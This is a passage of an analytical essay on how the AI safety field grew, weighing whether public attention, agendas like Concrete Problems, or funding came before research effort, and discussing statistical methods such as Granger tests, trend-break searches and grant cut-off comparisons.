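| Robustness papers (broad sense) | Slow growth from 2015 | Mid-2013 to early 2015 |
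| Robustness papers (broad sense) | Fast growth from 2017 | Mid-2015 to early 2017 |
| Safety spending | Up 87% in 2015 | January 2014 to December 2015 |
| Large new donors | Musk's gift in January 2015, grants later that year | Around the turn of 2015, then during 2015 |
| Reliable Machine Learning workshop | June 2016 | By 12 February 2016 |
| Researchers' support for more safety research | 49% in mid-2016 | Unknown, for lack of an earlier survey |

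For the second period the main fixed point is ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022.

| Series, 2020–2024 | What the data show | Likely date of the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' support for more safety research | About 20 points higher in mid-2022 than in 2016 | Mid-2016 to mid-2022 |
| Technical safety researchers | Faster growth from 2020, 2021 or 2022 | 2019–2022 |
| Press coverage of AI | Sixfold rise after ChatGPT | From December 2022 |
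| Safety preprints | Doubled in 2023 | January 2022 to September 2023 |
| Safety articles (broad sense) | Large jump in 2023 | January 2022 to September 2023 |
| Safety's share of conference papers | From 1.5% in 2023 to 4.2% in 2024 | Autumn 2022 to February 2024 |

Many of these ranges overlap, and where two do, either series could have moved first. Statistical tests can sometimes give a better indication of the order, because they use the shape of a whole series instead of one date.

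### Tests of which series moved first

The simplest test is lag correlation, which compares effort in year *t* with attention in year *t* − *j* for each lag *j*. If the correlation is highest at *j* = 2, attention seems to lead by two years. *Evaluation of Directed Causality Measures and Lag Estimations in Multivariate Time-Series* describes this method and notes that most tests of this kind require series whose mean and variance stay constant. Nearly every series on AI safety rises, so the analyst has to remove the trend first.

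*Temporal correlation between malaria and rainfall in Sri Lanka* fits a model that predicts rainfall from its own past, including the season, and keeps only the model's errors. It then applies the same model to malaria cases and correlates the two sets of errors to see whether unusually wet months come before unusually bad months for malaria. For AI safety, the same method could show whether unusually fast growth in attention comes before unusually fast growth in effort.

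Correlating two series requires many observations. As a rule of thumb, two unrelated series with *n* observations can show a correlation as large as 2/√*n* by chance. That is about 0.7 for eight yearly figures, so only a very strong relationship would stand out, compared with about 0.2 for eight years of monthly figures.

A Granger test asks whether the past of one series improves the forecast of another. *Inferring causation from time series in Earth system sciences* explains that the test compares the forecast errors with and without that past. With two earlier years of each series, the forecast is

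*y*ₜ = *a* + *b*₁*y*ₜ₋₁ + *b*₂*y*ₜ₋₂ + *c*₁*x*ₜ₋₁ + *c*₂*x*ₜ₋₂ + error

where *y* might be effort and *x* attention. If *c*₁ and *c*₂ are both zero, past attention adds nothing to what past effort already predicts. The analyst then swaps the two series and repeats the test. The formula has five coefficients, and eight yearly figures supply only six years to fit them to, because the first two have no complete past. Four yearly figures supply two.

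Yearly data can also give a false answer. *Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality* (2015) simulated series in which *x* influenced *y*, then skipped time points or averaged over them. Two modified tests gave no false results, but the standard test was less robust. *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes* (2016) found no such errors in a very simple model. A yearly paper count combines twelve months of papers, and an analyst with only the yearly figures can't check whether this has distorted the result.

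Economists had the same difficulty measuring how long research takes to produce patents. Hall, Griliches and Hausman (1984), in *Is There a Lag?*, had data on 642 American manufacturers, a far larger sample than anyone has for AI safety, but only eight to ten yearly research budgets for each. The budgets changed so little that the correlation between one year's and the next was about 0.99. In a simple Granger test, past patents did not help predict a firm's research spending. The reverse test was difficult because patent counts are whole numbers and often very small, as counts of safety papers were in 2019. Patents and spending clearly moved together within the same year, but Hall and colleagues concluded that the detailed timing was "beyond the scope of annual data".

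A trend-break search needs only one series. The analyst fits a line to the logarithm of the counts, allows its slope to change once, and tries every possible date for the change. Contaldi (2026) did this in *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?* for all monthly arXiv submissions since 2010, adjusting for the calendar month, the number of weekdays and the pandemic. The paper chose the best date using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra coefficients, and included every other date that scored almost as well in the range of uncertainty.

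When Contaldi allowed one break in growth after the pandemic, the estimated range for its date was October 2022 to February 2023, which suggests ChatGPT as the cause. When he allowed a second break, the best fit placed one around the start of 2026 and moved the earlier one to mid-2022, before ChatGPT's release. So even 200 monthly figures were not enough to establish whether growth sped up before or after the release. Contaldi thinks the earlier break may just be the recovery from a post-pandemic dip.

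The analyst can instead fix the date in advance. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) measured the share of medical preprints that used a punctuation mark associated with AI writing, over 24 quarters, and registered ChatGPT's release as the break date before the analysis. The slope rose sharply after that date, but the share didn't jump immediately; it stayed near 4% for three quarters before it climbed. Fixing the date guards against choosing whichever break looks best, but it can't show when the change began, which in this case was most of a year after the release.

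### Why steady growth hides the lag

More data of the same kind would not remove the main obstacle. Suppose that attention *A* grows exponentially at rate *g*, and that effort *E* is proportional to attention *k* years earlier:

*A*(*t*) = *A*₀ × e^(*gt*)

*E*(*t*) = *c* × *A*(*t* − *k*) = *c* × e^(−*gk*) × *A*(*t*)

Effort is then a constant multiple of attention in the same year, one year earlier or five years later, because shifting an exponential curve in time is the same as multiplying it by a positive constant. The two series are therefore perfectly correlated at every lag. The lag *k* appears only in the factor *c* × e^(−*gk*), and since *c* is also unknown, nobody can work out *k* from the data.

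Suppose attention doubles every year and effort, in whatever units, is always a quarter of it. These series fit a lag of two years with *c* = 1, but they fit a lag of zero with *c* = 1/4 equally well. They also fit *k* = −2 with *c* = 1/16, where effort comes two years before attention, so the data cannot even show which came first.

Valaška and Boďová (2026) derive the same result in *Observation delays can bias inference of selective advantage in evolutionary competition* for competing virus variants, whose cases laboratories record some days after infection. If infections grow exponentially, the delay changes the recorded counts by a constant factor but doesn't change their growth rate, even when the delay varies randomly from case to case. This is relevant to papers and grants, whose delays also vary.

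With a fixed delay *k*, the growth rate in the delayed series at time *t* is the true growth rate at *t* − *k*. For example, if growth in attention had sped up in July 2014 and growth in effort had sped up in the same way in July 2015, the lag would be one year. Only departures from the trend can reveal *k*, and they must be real changes, because errors in counting attention do not reappear later in effort.

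### What four yearly figures can show

Farquhar's spending estimates, published through AI Impacts, are $1.75 million for 2014, $3.28 million for 2015 and $6.56 million for 2016, with a forecast of $10.5 million for 2017. These four figures lie very close to an exponential curve, with a correlation of 0.997 between the logarithm of spending and the calendar year. Any other series that grew steadily over those years would therefore match spending almost perfectly at any lag.

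The best-fitting curve grows by 83% a year. Actual spending was about 2% below the curve in 2014, almost exactly on it in 2015, 9% above in 2016 and 5% below in 2017. A lag can be estimated only from these small departures. The largest, in 2016, is about $0.5 million, less than the cost of two researchers at the $300,000 each that Farquhar assumed for companies. The 2017 departure is even less reliable, because Farquhar's breakdown of spending by type of work, published with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), adds up to $9.09 million instead of $10.5 million.

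Yearly totals also don't show when spending changed within a year. Suppose spending stayed at the 2014 rate until a single jump. The 2015 total would be $3.28 million whether spending jumped to $3.28 million a year in January or to $4.81 million a year in July. The figures therefore can't show whether spending responded to MIRI's agenda in December 2014, the open letter in January 2015 or something later in the spring.

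The 2016 total also can't show whether spending rose before or after *Concrete Problems* came out in June. Spending could have stayed at the 2015 rate until then and jumped to about $9.5 million a year afterward, which would fit the forecast for 2017. Award dates, which the yearly totals don't include, make this unlikely, because more than half of the 2016 rise came from grants that the Future of Life Institute had awarded in 2015. *Timeline of AI safety* has the same limitation as the totals when it lists *Concrete Problems* and Open Philanthropy's decision to focus on AI safety together under 2016.

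### How monthly preprint counts would help

arXiv records the day of every submission, so five years of preprints provide 60 monthly figures instead of five yearly ones. An analyst could divide the safety preprints by all AI preprints each month and search that share for a break.

Monthly counts would be more precise in years with more papers. The 351 safety preprints of 2021 average about 29 a month, and chance alone would move a typical month by up to 36% either way. That margin would fall to 23% in 2023, with about 74 preprints a month, and to 11% in 2025, with about 318. In 2023, a lasting doubling would show up within a few months, while a 20% rise might take a year to confirm. The method would work much less well for 2014 to 2016. If a dozen researchers each wrote two papers a year, the monthly count would be about two, and an analyst would have to combine months again.

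Monthly counts tend to rise around conference deadlines, so the model needs an adjustment for each calendar month. A deadline that moves from one year to the next can look like a break. Recent months are also harder to compare with earlier ones. Contaldi found that submissions outside computer science rose 17% above their trend after AI agents became able to do extended research, although submissions in the main AI category did not rise above trend. In October 2026 arXiv began limiting each person to two new submissions a month.

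Contaldi's results for separate categories show how wide the range of possible dates might be. In the category for language research, the best estimate for a single break was February 2024, with a range from November 2023 to August 2024. The break was probably a slowdown, since growth in 2025 was half the average rate for the whole period. For the main AI category, the range was sixteen months and the evidence for any break was very weak. Contaldi searched these categories only from January 2023, so the search could not have found a break at ChatGPT's release. An AI agent retrieved the data, ran the analysis and drafted the paper in under four hours, and a similar search of safety preprints should take no longer.

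### Spending in 2015

Despite these limits, the order of some events is clear. Measured spending on AI safety grew in 2015, after *Superintelligence* and MIRI's agenda but before *Concrete Problems*.

Safety spending grew under any narrow definition. CEA's breakdown puts technical research alone at $0.95 million in 2014 and $2.35 million in 2015, about two and a half times as much. Without the companies, whose figures are the roughest, total spending still rose by 47%. Counting grants when donors awarded them makes the rise in 2015 much larger.

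The lag matters more, and it affects the two halves of the statement in opposite ways.

| Assumed lag | Decisions behind the 2015 spending | Compared with *Superintelligence* | Compared with MIRI's published agenda | Compared with *Concrete Problems* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | January–December 2015 | After | After | Before |
| 6 months | July 2014–June 2015 | After | About half before | Before |
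| 12 months | January–December 2014 | About half before | Nearly all before | Before |

A longer lag between deciding and spending would put the decisions even further ahead of *Concrete Problems*, so they would still come before it. They come after the book and MIRI's agenda only if organisations spent the money within a few months of deciding to. Much of the rise in 2015 came from MIRI's own budget and from researchers at companies, where a lag of a few months is plausible but a year is possible.

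A single donor's record can give a later date. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that Open Philanthropy's awards for technical safety rose from $1.2 million in 2015 to $6.6 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017. In 2016, about $5.6 million went to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which launched that August, two months after *Concrete Problems*. In 2017, $30 million went to OpenAI in one grant. These figures date only one funder's growth, most of which came from these two decisions.

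The order is different for AI safety in the broad sense. Research on AI ethics was growing quickly from 2010, before all three documents. The number of robustness papers grew quickly from 2017, but the decisions behind that growth may have come before or after *Concrete Problems*.

### Papers in 2023 and 2024

Safety's share of conference papers nearly tripled in 2024. By then MIRI's agenda was nine years old and *Concrete Problems* seven, so the jump came after both, even allowing for any plausible research lag. Whether it also followed ChatGPT's release is less certain. Authors submitted the 2024 papers about 10 to 18 months after the release, so any project that took less than 10 months began after it, and any that took more than 18 months began before it. Most machine-learning projects are probably short enough that most of these papers began after the release. But a rejection adds about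 four months, so some surely began earlier.

Preprints give a similar date by a different method. The interpretability row covers research into how trained models work internally. The human feedback row covers reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and related methods. RLHF trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.

| Preprints | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Fastest growth |
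|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI safety | 351 | 427 | 890 | 2,191 | 3,813 | 2024 (×2.5) |
| Human feedback | 25 | 43 | 275 | 1,010 | 1,777 | 2023 (×6.4) |
| Interpretability | 69 | 81 | 125 | 257 | 657 | 2025 (×2.6) |

AI research as a whole also grew, but too slowly to explain the totals. Submissions to arXiv's main AI category grew by about 47% a year, according to Contaldi, while safety preprints grew by 108% in 2023 and 146% in 2024. In 2022 safety preprints grew by only 22%, so their share of AI preprints probably fell that year. As with other keyword counts, the spread of phrases such as "AI safety" may account for part of the later rise.

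The choice of topic can move the date of fastest growth by two years. An analyst who treats human feedback as the core of safety research would put it in 2023, and one who studies interpretability would put it in 2025. Both dates come after ChatGPT's release, but the 2025 preprints appeared more than two years after it, which is a long time for a direct response.

Only part of the finding holds when AI safety is defined broadly, because ETO's count of safety articles also jumped in 2023 but their share of AI research stayed at about 2%.

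Funding has the least stable place in the sequence, because its position depends on the lag assumed. Open Philanthropy's awards for technical safety reached $81.7 million in 2021 and had fallen to about $46 million by 2023, while the number of papers multiplied. With no lag, then, funding and papers moved in opposite directions, but with a two-year lag, the peak in funding lines up with the first jump in preprints. One peak and one jump will always line up at some lag, so this match is not evidence that two years is the right one. *A genealogy of AI safety* describes money and research attention as systematically out of sync. Its most striking example is interpretability, which has about 37 times as many papers as its grants would predict. That figure compares total amounts, so it cannot show whether the money or the papers came first.

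## Why an earlier date does not establish a cause

Even if attention to AI risk rose before research on it, the attention might have had no effect on the research. Inferring that the attention caused the growth because it came first can be wrong for several reasons, and the history of AI safety has an example of each.

### A common cause

Suppose every advance in AI reaches the newspapers within a month and changes what researchers publish two years later. Press attention will then rise almost two years before research effort, even if the papers would have appeared on the same dates without any press coverage.

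Progress in deep learning is the obvious candidate for a common cause. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the formation of both AI safety and AI ethics as fields to the mid-2010s, when organisations were starting to use AI systems. The two fields had mostly different founders and concerns, so their similar timing is some evidence that they had a common cause.

Toner and Acharya found another hint when they compared three topics. Research on robustness and interpretability, much of it about deep learning, grew very rapidly in the second half of the 2010s. Research on reward learning, in which a system learns what people want from their behaviour or feedback, started from a higher level and grew less sharply. Most of that work concerned robots, and Toner and Acharya suggest that interest in robotics had been steadier than interest in deep learning. If they are right, each topic grew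 with the technology it depended on. But they offered this explanation after seeing the curves, and three topics are too few to test it.

### Anticipation

People act on what they expect to happen. If researchers write an agenda because they think a donor will soon fund such work, the agenda will predate the gift, even though the prospect of the gift prompted it.

Elon Musk was at the Puerto Rico conference that led to the research priorities document, and his gift followed. That order does not establish that the agenda attracted the money, because dates cannot show what the organisers expected. Anyone at the conference who thought a gift was likely had a good reason to list problems worth funding.

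*Concrete Problems* raises the same doubt, because four of its authors advised Open Philanthropy, which made much larger grants for AI safety soon afterwards. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, written for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2017) studied how young fields had grown, choosing cases partly for their resemblance to research on AI risk as it looked in mid-2016. Open Philanthropy was therefore thinking about how to build the field around the time the paper came out, and its advisers may have known. There is no evidence that this influenced them, and Amodei traced the paper to his own interest in safety and to failures he had seen in real systems. Dated drafts and emails could settle the matter by showing when the authors first heard that money might be available.

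### Feedback

Attention and research can also cause each other. The 2015 open letter brought press coverage, Musk's gift paid for research, and grant recipients then had results to publicise. The chronology in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) includes a European Research Council grant to Nick Bostrom, whose book had drawn much of the early attention. When attention comes both before and after research, the question of which came first has no single answer.

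Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, describe the growth of a field with a model from epidemiology. Researchers who might take up an idea are "susceptible". They become "exposed" when they learn of it from someone already working on it, and start publishing on it themselves after a period of training. The number of people newly exposed each year is

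*β* × *S* × *I* / *N*

where *S* is the number of susceptible people, *I* is the number of active researchers, *N* is the total population and *β* measures how effectively active researchers pass the idea on. If a researcher stays active for 1/*γ* years on average, each early researcher recruits about *β*/*γ* others. For quantum computing the estimates were *β* = 3.78 and *γ* = 1.18, or 3.2 recruits each. Across six fields, training took between 1.4 and 5 years.

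While a field is growing exponentially, doubling the number of founders brings later milestones forward by only one doubling time. If the field doubles every two years, a publicity campaign that recruits ten founders instead of five means the field reaches them two years sooner. An agenda that makes the idea easier to pass on raises the growth rate, so its effect keeps increasing. The campaign may therefore explain little of the field's eventual size, even if it came first.

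The model cannot show what raised the growth rate. It fitted the number of quantum computing researchers well, but only after Bettencourt and colleagues let the pool of potential recruits start growing in 1990. They acknowledge that longer training or a changing contact rate might also fit the data.

### Relabelling

Researchers can relabel existing work as "AI safety" in an afternoon, but starting a new line of research takes months or years. A count based on labels may therefore change almost immediately in response to publicity.

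Much of the research on reward learning could have been relabeled as alignment. The three most cited works in Toner and Acharya's reward learning groups date from 2000, 2004 and 2009. Much of the later research in these groups also had other purposes, such as making robots respond better to individual users. If researchers began to describe the same work as alignment after 2016, a keyword search would show a new field appearing just after *Concrete Problems*.

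An analyst can check for relabeling by reading what the same people wrote before and after they adopted the "AI safety" label. If the methods and experiments stayed the same and only the introductions changed, effort did not grow. Some researchers may adopt the label first and change their research later, so the check has to cover several years.

### Hindsight

People who write the history of a successful field already know which documents became famous, and tend to look for causes among them. Roytburg and Miller write that alignment, control and interpretability research emerged from the agenda in *Concrete Problems*. But the most cited paper in Toner and Acharya's interpretability groups, which introduced a way to see what happens inside image-recognition networks, came out in 2014, before *Concrete Problems*. *Concrete Problems* therefore cannot have started interpretability research,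 though it may have brought safety researchers to it.

Citation counts do not establish a cause either. Toner and Acharya also found a group of 1,268 papers on AI risk and the future of AI, of which about 41% seemed relevant to safety. By far the most cited work in the group was Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, a popular book from 2005 that predicted machines would overtake human intelligence within decades. Few people would call it the origin of AI safety research. *Concrete Problems* came second, ahead of *Superintelligence*, but the number of papers in the group has grown steadily since 2010, so neither work stands out as a turning point.

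Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment faced a related problem when they studied how ten technology fields, from fusion power to RNA vaccines, became self-sustaining, meaning able to survive without a particular small group of people or funders. For each field, they recorded when this happened and when 29 possible causes appeared. The same person made both judgements, and they worry that this person may have favoured years in which several causes appeared together. For AI safety, one analyst could list the candidate events before seeing any data on growth, and another could date the field's take-off without seeing the list.

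### What dates can still rule out

These problems all affect the inference that an earlier event caused a later one. Using dates to rule out a cause is much safer, because a cause cannot come after its effect. For example, *Concrete Problems*, published in 2016, cannot explain why spending rose in 2015.

A cause comes before its effect even when people act in anticipation. If researchers acted because they expected a grant, the cause was their expectation, which they had before they acted. An analyst who rules out the grant because it came later therefore also has to establish when the expectation began before ruling out money altogether.

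A late date rules out an event only as a cause of the growth that came before it, and the event may still have contributed to later growth. An early date is weak evidence that an event caused the growth, since thousands of events that nobody would suspect also came before it. To choose among the earlier events, an analyst has to estimate what would have happened without each one.

### Topics that Concrete Problems named

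To estimate the effect of *Concrete Problems*, one could compare the topics it named with similar topics it left out. If both groups grew at the same rate until 2016 and the named topics then grew faster, the paper may have helped them. General progress in AI would not explain the difference if it affected both groups equally.

The paper counts in this example are invented.

| Topics | 2010–2012 | 2013–2015 | 2017–2019 |
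|---|---|---|---|
| Named in the paper | 20 | 40 | 200 |
| Similar but not named | 25 | 50 | 150 |

Both groups doubled before *Concrete Problems* appeared. Afterwards the named topics grew fivefold and the others threefold. If the named topics had also grown threefold, they would have reached 40 × 3 = 120 papers. They reached 200, which is 80 papers, or 67%, more than that. Someone who compared only the named topics before and after would have attributed all 160 additional papers to *Concrete Problems*.

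The earliest column affects the comparison as much as the last. If the named topics had started with 12 papers instead of 20, they would have grown 3.3-fold by 2013–2015 while the others doubled, a ratio of 1.67. The ratio after the paper is also 1.67 (5/3), so the named topics' lead in growth would not have changed.

Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, made this kind of comparison for 405 prizes and more than 11,000 topics. They matched each topic whose researchers had won a prize with five others from the same discipline. The matched topics had grown at about the same rate in each of the previous ten years on six measures, including papers, citations and new researchers. Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics were producing 40% more papers than the matched ones. In a smaller sample of medical topics, differences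 in government funding did not explain the gap. Jin and colleagues still describe the link as statistical rather than causal. Prize committees may be good at spotting topics that are about to grow.

None of the counts of AI safety papers described earlier includes this comparison for *Concrete Problems*, and it would be harder to do than in the prize study. Amodei and colleagues chose problems they considered ready for experiments, so research on them might have grown faster even without the paper. Some of the problems also had too few papers before 2016 to be matched with other topics on ten years of growth. The comparison topics would have to come from the same branches of machine learning, because reinforcement learning was advancing quickly in 2016 and several of the named problems depend on it. An analyst would have to sort papers by content, since researchers might have studied reward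 hacking before 2016 under another name.

The paper could also have affected the topics it did not name. If it drew researchers away from them, the comparison would exaggerate the number of additional safety papers. If it made safety research in general more respectable, both groups of topics would have grown and the comparison would understate the paper's effect.

### Applicants near a grant cut-off

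The effect of money is easier to isolate. Suppose a funder scores every proposal and pays for those that score at least 70. Applicants who scored 69 and 71 are probably much alike, so if those who scored 71 later write more safety papers, the grant is the likely reason. Comparing all funded applicants with all rejected ones would be misleading, because the funded applicants had stronger proposals and might have written more papers anyway.

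Economists have used this method to study research grants in other sciences. The studies of AI safety funding described earlier do not use it. They draw mainly on budgets and lists of awards, and the method also requires the scores and later careers of rejected applicants.

Training programmes might have enough applicants to compare those who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. Transformer reports that applications to the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program (MATS), which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about 20-fold in three years, and that getting in is now almost as hard as getting into Harvard, so many rejected applicants must have come close. But even with 50 people on each side of the cut-off, if about half of them were still doing safety research two years later, the margin of error on the difference would be about 20 percentage points. A single year's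 intake would therefore show only a large effect, and the programme would have to combine several years to detect a smaller one. Rejected applicants may also find a place elsewhere, which would make MATS seem less useful than it is.

The result would apply to applicants near the cut-off, whose careers a grant or fellowship may change more than those of the strongest applicants. It would also leave out anyone who entered the field because they saw that funding existed, including people who never applied. The method can therefore show whether money produced additional research, but it provides little evidence about what first drew people to the field.

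### Asking why researchers entered

Papers contain some evidence of why their authors wrote them. The compilers of the three-conference count searched acknowledgements for safety organisations and funders, and found them in only a minority of recent papers. Citations can add evidence if someone checks how authors use them. A paper that takes its research question from *Concrete Problems* is better evidence of influence than one that cites it in a list of ten references. Both kinds of evidence are incomplete, because few authors mention informal influences, such as a friend who introduced them to the subject.

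Researchers can ask people about such influences directly, in interviews and surveys. In late 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people, most of them doing or interested in work meant to improve the long-term future, which includes AI safety among other subjects. According to Eli Rose's write-up, when respondents divided the credit for the largest influences on their path, they gave about 40% to organisations, 30% to particular people, 15% to books and other written work, and 10% to local groups and online forums. By several measures, the works of Bostrom and Yudkowsky were among the most important influences. Most of the influences probably date from 2015 to 2018, which covers much of the early period.

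These figures support the field-building account, but Open Philanthropy mainly invited people its staff or advisers knew and thought promising, so people with no link to its network had little chance of being asked. Rose also warns that the survey collected mostly success stories. If a book inspired 20 people and put off 200, only the 20 could appear in the results.

People's explanations may also come partly from those around them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises the study by Ahmed and colleagues as describing a community with close networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on reputation. Members of such a community may come to tell similar stories about how they joined. When someone asked people who had moved from machine learning into safety what had persuaded them, three said that *Superintelligence* had influenced them deeply. Another recipient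 of the question later pointed out that they had not mentioned the book.

Surveys taken at a single moment also make it hard to tell which of two things influenced the other. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* found that the more researchers had thought about the social effects of advanced AI, the higher the priority they wanted safety to have. As in Field's survey, the influence could have run either way, since researchers who already cared about safety may have thought more about these effects. An interviewer could find out by questioning doctoral students when they start and again five years later, and asking the second time what they had read or whom they had met in between.

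### Attention without an agenda, and the reverse

Some episodes contain only one of the supposed causes. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* magazine warning that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could endanger humanity. The essay was widely debated, but Joy mainly proposed giving up the most dangerous research, which left computer scientists little to work on. In 2014 only a handful of people worked on AI safety. This fits the idea that attention needs an agenda to produce effort, but it fits the progress account just as well, because AI in 2000 was too weak to make the danger seem close.

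Muehlhauser describes two other fields, cryonics (freezing people in the hope that future medicine can revive them) and molecular nanotechnology (which aims to build objects atom by atom). Early advocates of both sought and won a lot of media coverage before doing much technical work, and dismissed scientists in neighbouring fields. Those scientists then shut them out, and both fields grew very slowly. Publicity without research may therefore do harm as well as failing to help. However, Muehlhauser is very uncertain about this explanation, and says that doubts about whether either technology could work might fully explain the slow growth.

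MIRI's agenda of December 2014 set out research problems during a period of high public attention, but few machine-learning researchers took them up. *Concrete Problems* followed only 18 months later, so progress in AI cannot easily explain why it was better received. Besides proposing different problems, *Concrete Problems* had authors at Google and OpenAI, while MIRI was a small institute outside academia. The comparison shows that publishing an agenda is not enough to attract researchers, but it cannot show whether *Concrete Problems* did better because its problems were testable or because its authors were well placed.

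Related problems also attracted researchers who had no particular concern about advanced AI. Research on adversarial examples began with the discovery that tiny changes to a picture could make a network classify a school bus as an ostrich. According to *Studying People to Study AI*, AI ethics gained momentum when systems in use began to cause visible harm. Both subjects grew in the 2010s, so AI safety in the broad sense could grow without fear of superintelligence. Their growth rates also give a rough idea of how fast safety research might have grown without that fear. If work on reward hacking grew no faster than work on fairness, for example, there would be little extra growth to attribute to Bostrom's book.

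Comparing countries can test a common cause more directly. Heart transplants and other medical advances raised ethical questions in both the United States and Europe, but bioethics became a powerful profession mainly in the United States. The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, points out that the technology therefore cannot explain the difference. He argues that the difference arose because the American Medical Association left ethical questions to individual doctors, so outsiders took them over, while European medical societies kept their authority.

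AI progress also reached many countries at about the same time. Toner and Acharya found that the European Union was close behind the United States in interpretability research, and China much further behind. They suggest that the EU's 2016 data protection law may have encouraged this work in Europe, because it seemed to give people a right to have automated decisions explained. They do not test this, but an analyst could check whether European growth pulled ahead only after the law was proposed.

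### What came first in other fields

Methods, discoveries and emergencies do not come in the same order in every science. Quantum computing attracted some interest from the late 1960s but grew rapidly only from the mid-1990s, after researchers had found algorithms that would outperform ordinary computers and built the first simple devices. Research on H5N1 bird flu began in earnest after people fell ill with it in Hong Kong in 1997. With prions, the misfolded proteins behind mad cow disease, the key discovery came in 1982 and the public alarm about a decade later. Bettencourt and colleagues fitted the same model to all three fields despite these differences.

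Quantum computing looks like the best precedent for the tractability account. Until around 1994, the number of new papers each year rose in proportion to the number of new authors. Afterwards it rose as the number of new authors to the power of 1.37, so doubling the new authors multiplied the new papers by about 2.6. Bettencourt and colleagues connect the change to new algorithms and experiments, but they also say heavy funding and media attention may explain such high productivity. One of those algorithms, Peter Shor's method for factoring large numbers, gave researchers something to build on and, because it threatened widely used encryption, gave governments a reason to fund research at the same time.

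Snodin and Kinniment looked for events that often occurred in the 20 years before a field became self-sustaining. In that period, most of the eight fields that succeeded had practical work, early prototypes, a network of researchers, a key paper, and funding from sources that accepted a high risk of failure. Wide public awareness and a famous advocate were not necessary. These findings mildly support the tractability and field-building accounts. But the two fields that had not become self-sustaining had also had such funding for a decade or more, so it was not sufficient. Snodin and Kinniment stress that they cannot establish causes from these data, and that their choice of fields may have affected the results.

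Patterns of collaboration can also show when a field formed. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, mapped which researchers in nine fields had written papers together. Each field began as separate small groups, which later joined into one large network that included most authors. This happened with as few as 18 authors in bird flu research and as many as 6,285 in sustainability science. *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity* (2018) found the same change across many more fields, using over 189,000 articles. Bettencourt and Kaiser think it happens once researchers share questions, concepts and methods.

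An analyst could draw the same network for AI safety and see whether the groups joined before or after *Concrete Problems* was published. If they joined before, researchers probably had enough in common to work together without the paper. If they joined afterwards, the paper might have supplied the shared questions, but a grant programme that brought the same people together might also have done so.
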